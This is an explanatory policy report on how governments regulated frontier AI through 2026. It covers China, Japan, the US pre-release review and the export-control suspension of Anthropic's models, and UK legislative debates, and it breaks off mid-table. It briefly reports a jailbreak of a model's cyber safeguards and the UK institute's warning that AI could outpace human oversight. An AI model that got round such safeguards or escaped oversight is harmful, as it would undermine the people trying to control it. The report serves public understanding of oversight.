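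Chinese officials write about catastrophic risk mainly in guidance. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and China's cyber emergency centre released in September 2025, warns that AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and could escape human control. Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into that statute for the first time and commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and assessment. It sets goals for the authorities but does not name any dangerous capability that developers must test for.

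By early 2026, China therefore had the inspectors, the filing system and the power to stop a product. It could extend these to frontier risks faster than most countries could build them, but it had not yet done so in a binding rule.

### Japan: a statute without penalties

Japan has endorsed all four summit texts. Its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and the law took full effect on 1 September. The Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies is mainly meant to help the industry grow. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan. Companies must cooperate with government measures. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice, but the Act sets no fine for companies that ignore the advice.

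Japan's AI law is in force, but it does not create a binding duty on developers, because a breach has no legal consequence. South Korea's law at least provides for fines. Defenders of Japan's approach can point out that its criminal, copyright and privacy laws still apply to AI, and that large Japanese companies seldom defy official guidance. The argument about official guidance is much weaker for frontier developers, because nearly all frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, which have less reason to worry about their standing with the Japanese government.

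### Binding duties arrived as the summits moved on

The Paris summit took place in February 2025 and the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Between the two, the EU began requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which took effect seven weeks before the date on the New Delhi Declaration. The EU endorsed that declaration, which does not mention risk, half a year after its own requirements began to apply.

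Lawmakers and summit hosts worked on different schedules. The EU had set its timetable in 2024, soon after the Bletchley summit, and California's legislature was responding to a veto and an expert report. Summit hosts start again each year with a new theme. They also need the agreement of every government that signs, which in 2026 included an American administration hostile to regulation, while the European Parliament and the California legislature each needed only a majority.

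## April to December 2026: Washington reviews and restricts models without a new law

In 2026 the Trump administration began to influence when the most capable American models reached the public, although its vice-president had told the Paris summit that he was not there to discuss AI safety. Without a new statute, the administration set up a voluntary review of new models, asked OpenAI to limit one release, and used export-control law in a way that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days. In December 2026 only the voluntary review was still in place.

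### A restricted model and a postponed order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and withheld it from the general public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for models of this kind. If only trusted organisations, such as banks, have the model for the first few weeks, they can find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals can use the model to break in.

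The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI, the department's renamed AI safety institute, would evaluate their models before deployment (AI Law Wiki, 2026). No statute required any of the five companies to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials later told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

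The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the draft asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign an order the next day but called off the signing, reportedly after technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

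The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with a limit of 30 days. SiliconANGLE calls the final text narrower than the May version. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls it nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. The two accounts may refer to different drafts.

### What Order 14409 asks of developers

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold is therefore secret, unlike the compute thresholds in European and state law, although officials may share the assessments with developers.

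Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might then wait weeks or months after the partners got it, and the order sets no limit on that wait.

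The order binds only federal agencies. Unlike President Biden's reporting duty, it invokes no statute that would compel a company to answer, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer covers only section 3, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

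Cyberattacks are the only recurring concern about catastrophic risk that the testing process addresses. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's criteria for testing. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. Most of the order's other tasks also concern cybersecurity, including a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE.

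### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model on general sale. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

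The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

Commerce relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved access for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again on 1 July.

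### How a letter can bind one company

Export-control law usually works through published lists of goods and technologies. The Commerce Department can also notify a company by an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general rule would need. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025.

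The law also applies to transfers inside the United States, which it calls "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

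Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that such letters had been used before, but never this broadly. This one applied to every foreign national in the world, while earlier letters had mostly concerned sales to named parties and often came before public restrictions on the same trade.

### Lawyers' doubts

Three days after the letter arrived, before its text was public, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and later legal analyses were more sceptical.

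The hardest question for the government is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export-control bureau said remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House passed its remote-access bill in January because it believed the bureau lacked the power to restrict such use.

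Commerce could reply that access can still give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of software that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code that programmers write. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of copying a model through its answers probably does not make access to the model one either.

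Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. This avoids the difficulty about access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But while it would justify blocking the dangerous answers, it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work. Commerce's letter also addressed the two models, not particular answers.

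A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend, since they are the technology itself. But it would not have addressed the danger, because ordinary users never handle the weights. It would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw. The administration had also weakened its own case for controlling weights. A Biden rule of January 2025 had put them on the control list, and Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it stifled innovation.

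The provision on military intelligence is also a poor fit, because it concerns a limited group of countries, while the letter applied even to a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, since the models could reportedly find unknown flaws and write working attack code. But it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person.

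Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, brought the first court challenge on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. As Rozenshtein relates it, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and described the export control as a last resort. An official quoted in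 Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said it had watched a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said that outside testers, including the American and British governments, had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a method that unlocked its cyber abilities generally.

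The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a general standard of recalling models over one narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases. This is a strong objection to such a standard, though the government could answer that a broken safeguard matters more on a more capable model.

An experiment could settle much of the factual dispute. If GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws without a jailbreak, withdrawing Fable protected very little. If the jailbreak let people do things with Fable that no other public model could do, the government had a good reason to act quickly. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Amazon's reported role makes it somewhat less likely that the complaint was invented, because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and had little reason to invent one.

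There were other reasons to suspect that the June export letter was a punishment. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and after the letter Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated having kicked the company out of the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. On 28 August a federal judge ruled that the administration's earlier measures against Anthropic, including the supply-chain designation, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That ruling came in a separate dispute, so it does not prove that the letter was a punishment.

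Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A review by several agencies would have given some protection against a decision based on a grudge or a technical mistake.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).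 On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

The government published no order and cited no law in this case. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI could have refused without breaking any rule, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then declined to publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them. On 4 August officials briefed selected companies, and firms that were not invited had to guess what the framework said.

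What the public knows comes mostly from people at those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites without naming:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model sits in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
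- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the tests more realistic, since a half-trained model may lack abilities the finished one has. But a serious finding would then come after the company had spent most of the money and announced a release date.

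The framework excludes open models, which is a large gap because their developers cannot recall them. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models. Even that would do little about Chinese developers. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

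Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework under freedom of information law in August and sued in September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that each new model passing through the review was subject to rules the public could not examine in time. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) says they include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

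The government relied partly on the classified-information exemption for that document. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the document contains classified passages or officials classified it later.

### Is this licensing in practice?

In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). He makes the argument at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but the administration now decides which models need review, who may use them early and, in OpenAI's case, when the public gets them. The letter to Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request.

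Critics of regulation reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, said the order had really set up an involuntary approval system, and that events in June had confirmed it. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

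Just Security published an opposing analysis, arguing that the order's text creates no licence and that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it relies on no statute that would allow it. On this view, the courts would quickly stop an attempt to require permits. This is probably legally correct, but a court can act only if somebody sues. Anthropic complied the same evening, and a company losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate before suing.

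There is also less of a system than the word "licensing" suggests:

| Part of a licensing system | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published standard | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
| Application | Developers may ask whether a model is covered |
| Decision before release | A request to OpenAI in June, followed by clearance in July |
| Penalty for releasing without permission | None under Order 14409; export-control penalties if Commerce has sent a letter |
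| Appeal | None in the order; a company can challenge a letter in court |

"Licensing in practice" describes OpenAI's position in the summer of 2026 fairly well. It is less accurate for the industry as a whole, since the framework leaves out open models and probably many companies with weaker systems. Most of the evidence of compulsion comes from one month, and the threat behind that compulsion depends on the disputed theory that using a model is an export.

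Conner thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set by statute. Both proposals are therefore closer to the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 than to the administration's declared policy. Both critics object that the administration acted without published rules, with which developers would have known in advance what they had to prove and a court would have had a standard for reviewing the decision.

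The June letter was a one-off order and is no longer in force. The framework is still in force, but a developer can ignore it without breaking the law, so it reaches only the second of the five steps from a warning to an enforced duty.

### What Trump said in the autumn

Trump's public statements did little to help developers predict the next decision. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful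 management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. A president can dismiss the idea that AI will wipe out humanity and still fear that a model will help China break into a power station, and testing under Order 14409 covers only the second danger. He can also oppose regulation and still restrict a particular model, if regulation means general rules that bind the government as well as companies. The administration kept the ability to intervene without committing to when it would. Axios' *AI+ Government* had described this in June as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

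None of the four statements changed what developers must do. The task force could matter later because it puts the subject under the head of the intelligence agencies, but its announcement gave no one new power over companies.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, used a much older law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change the design of its models.

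The FTC's authority comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that Congress enacted in 1938. The ban does not mention AI, but it can give a voluntary promise some legal weight. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities but does not, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive, even though no federal law requires the tests. AI companies have made many such statements since the White House commitments of 2023.

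Unlike the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, a subpoena is compulsory, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. But the law mainly lets the FTC act after the fact and gives it no power to approve a model before release. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and usually has to obtain an order and then prove that the company broke it. If a developer promises little about safety, the FTC has fewer statements to challenge as deceptive, although the ban on unfair practices may still apply if the developer's product causes consumers substantial harm.

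## Britain's promised law on powerful models, July 2024 to December 2026

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and created a state institute to test frontier models, but it has no law that applies specifically to them. The Labour Party promised one before it won the general election of July 2024. Its two prime ministers since then, Keir Starmer and, from July 2026, Andy Burnham, have not introduced a bill.

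### The pledge and the narrow bill

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", whereas Rishi Sunak had declined to rush into legislation the year before. The new government set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. It promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, and none of the roughly 40 bills it announced that day was an AI bill.

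Ministers never published a draft. The Guardian reported in 2025 that they had in mind a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for testing by the state institute. The newspaper did not mention a compute threshold or penalty, or explain what would happen if a model did badly in the tests.

Even this narrow bill would have addressed a weakness of most other laws on frontier models, their reliance on developers' reports, by having the institute run the tests itself. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

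### Two reasons for waiting

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The concern was understandable, since nearly every company the bill would have covered was American and Britain wanted a trade deal with the United States. But President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting duty a month earlier, so Britain could expect a long delay if it waited for Washington's agreement.

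By June the plan had changed, and Kyle intended to introduce a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. Peers in the House of Lords had been holding up a separate data bill because they wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training. The promise of a later bill helped ministers get past that dispute, but it also tied a testing duty for a few companies to a much larger dispute between the technology industry and publishers, musicians and film-makers.

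In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any such bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one. When the Lords debated the case for an AI bill that June, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who had already introduced two of his own, spoke in favour (Hansard, 2026).

### What the institute can do without a law

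The testing body, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to give it access. It can also publish research and advise ministers. The institute is still part of the science and technology department, so Kyle's plan to make it independent has not been carried out either.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these arrangements in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's.

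If the institute found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer disagreed, the institute could argue with the company and warn ministers. No British law on AI would let the institute or ministers delay the release.

Voluntary testing has advantages. A company may show a research partner what it would hide from a regulator that could fine it, and good researchers may prefer testing models to building legal cases. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, has said that the institute's special access to American models is partly why the government wants to stay close to Washington. A clumsy law could damage that access. But cooperation has been uneven from the start, and the companies were slow to open their models to testing after Bletchley.

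The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including:

- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- no mandatory incident reporting;
- no power to restrict or halt a release;
- too little control over how companies use and contain models internally.

The EU's AI Act already addresses the first four of these for the largest models, and California's SB 53 covers incident reports and internal use. British legislators would therefore have working examples for much of what the committee wants. The committee found that no single approach was enough and suggested combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

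### Burnham at the United Nations

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He wanted governments to heed insiders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity's existence, and he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement.

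A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Burnham also stayed out of an initiative on global rules led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada. He said the British plan would include such efforts. Jones thought Britain could have joined the initiative and could then have offered to broker an agreement with Washington.

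Officials also told AI companies that Britain expected full visibility over new models and threatened to legislate if they did not provide it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less specific in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Such a threat may persuade a company to cooperate, but two years of postponed bills had made this one less credible.

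### Two different demands for a law

Ministers were by then facing calls for two very different bills, and the same Labour MP, Alex Sobel, was prominent in both.

Sobel chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called on 14 September for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also complains that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find or prevent a fault. The government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply of 20 November. That is a reasonable answer for a biased hiring tool, since Britain already has an equality regulator, but a poor one for a model that could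 help someone make a biological weapon, because no existing regulator has the job of testing for that.

Six days before the committee reported, Sobel had introduced his own bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham on 11 September asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI published the letter.

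The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support, so the refusal mattered more than the second reading scheduled for 13 November.

The case for a ban is that testing may come too late if it starts after someone has built a superintelligence. But a court would need to know what the law prohibits, and that is hard to define because nobody has built such a system and a developer may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained it. Legislators could instead limit training compute or the amount of AI research that AI does without people, but either limit would ban some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. A British ban would also leave laboratories in California and Beijing free to continue, which is why the signatories asked for a treaty as well.

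### The claim that copyright law is already a ban

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan offered another reason not to legislate. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he did not want to do "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and described superintelligence as effectively banned in Britain already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

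John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. A developer that copies works without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners but has probably not committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest British courts have come to ruling on training without permission. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

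Copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety law because whether a model infringes depends on its training data, not on how dangerous it is. A small, harmless model may infringe if it was trained on pirated novels, and any company that can afford the licences can train a dangerous model without infringing. In December 2024 Narayan's own government had also proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected, which would have removed most of the supposed ban.

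### The institute's letter of 29 November

At the end of November, the two directors of the AI Security Institute raised a more urgent concern in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham published the letter the next day.

Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. According to the transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026), the first said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. How far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, was "highly uncertain". In the second, the institute said it believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

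The letter also said that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Its evidence on the pace of change included a figure from OpenAI, which valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The figure shows how heavily the company relies on AI for research, but it measures usage, not results, so it cannot show how much faster the research went.

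Unlike the leaders who gave warnings in 2023, Burnham focused mainly on AI that improves itself, and he told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point". He linked the warning to a cyberattack that had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier. He said the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre had learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of that increase may be because victims got better at recognising AI's role. The attack on the department is also weak evidence about self-improvement, because people can use AI tools to attack a website without any model escaping control.

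### Four guardrails and one bill

Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 will agree at its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes its four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
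3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

On the third point, Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. This could be a major change, because experts working there may see failed tests and internal arguments that never reach a published report. But the proposal did not explain who would employ these experts, what documents they could demand, or what would happen if they raised an alarm.

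The announcement's only promise to legislate was to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and raise fines. It might require the operator of a British data centre that ran a frontier model to report an attack by hackers. But the bill, as the government describes it, would not require the developer to tell anyone if the model itself broke into another company's systems from abroad.

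| Part of the announcement | Status | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Promise to pass a bill | Possible duties as operators of data centres; none described for the dangers of their models |
| Amendment to that bill | Promise to table it | None; it commits to a review of whether the rules should cover government services |
| Manchester Compact | Aim for negotiation | None unless countries agree and then act on it |
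| International standards from the institute | For discussion before the G20 meets in Miami | None |
| Openness about risks, and evaluation with the institute's help | Request and offer to companies | Voluntary |

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government had put another £500 million in its Budget towards cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money could help the institute test more models, but it does not give the institute a right to access them.

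Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that the cyber bill did not fully address the wider problems of AI, although ministers could use it to add some requirements. A separate law had no timetable, so Labour's 2024 pledge is still at the second of the five steps from a warning to an enforced duty.

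### Principles first or a law first

In early December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, became an unusual supporter of the case for a British law. She called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, including models whose weights anyone can download. She wanted such checks to become an established requirement, as they are for aircraft and medicines. She put the institute's annual funding at £80 million and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one. Much of that spending probably pays for chips and buildings, so the ratio overstates the imbalance in testing.

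The next day, 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he rejected compulsory testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) summarises his argument that, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, a British law could do little to slow development but might leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself. Constantin (2026) quotes him on this point in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

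Reynolds is right that Parliament cannot stop a training run in Texas, but Metreweli had asked for access before release. Britain could require testing of any model sold there, wherever it was trained, as the EU does for its own market. OpenAI and Anthropic were still answering the European Commission's questions in December 2026, so the EU's stricter law had not driven them out. But Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a company could more easily release a model there late or not at all. A British law that accepted the documents companies already prepare for the EU would reduce that risk. Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London, so not all the developers are wholly foreign.

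Britain's dependence on American models is a problem with or without a British law. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, British customers lost access too. This gives ministers a reason to avoid angering Washington, but it also shows that Britain can lose access without having regulated anything.

The government's better argument is coordination. If the United States, China and the EU agreed on what counts as an incident and how to test for loss of control, a British law written afterwards could use the same definitions, and companies would have one set of rules. Burnham also believes that some companies would welcome this. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the prime minister said that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed. Byrne was less confident about voluntary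 openness and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

Agreement at the G20 will be difficult because its members include the United States, whose president had rejected global control of AI two months before Burnham proposed the compact. The summits in Paris and New Delhi had already shown how easily warnings are dropped from a text that many governments must accept. G20 declarations are also not legally binding, so even a successful compact would need national laws before anyone could compel a company to report an incident or admit an inspector. Waiting for it could delay a British duty until 2028 or later.

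Burnham accepted part of this criticism. He told MPs that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit to act, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports, and his government has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end. Byrne's committee wants a convention as well, and in November it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. It differs from the government in wanting domestic powers in the short and medium term, while the diplomacy continues. Two days after Burnham's warning, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of further cyberattacks, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

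## Which concerns became duties and which did not

By December 2026, enforceable law covered three of the five recurring concerns: help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Self-improving AI appears mostly in voluntary texts, and governments have only announced policies and exchanged assurances on nuclear command. Legislators required developers to write, assess and report, but none enacted a licence based on catastrophic risk, a compulsory off switch or a limit on how capable a model may become.

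### The five concerns

The steps in this table run from 1, a statement, to 5, an enforced duty.

| Concern | Strongest instrument anywhere | What it requires | Step in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents | 4 |
| Large cyberattacks | EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same | 4 |
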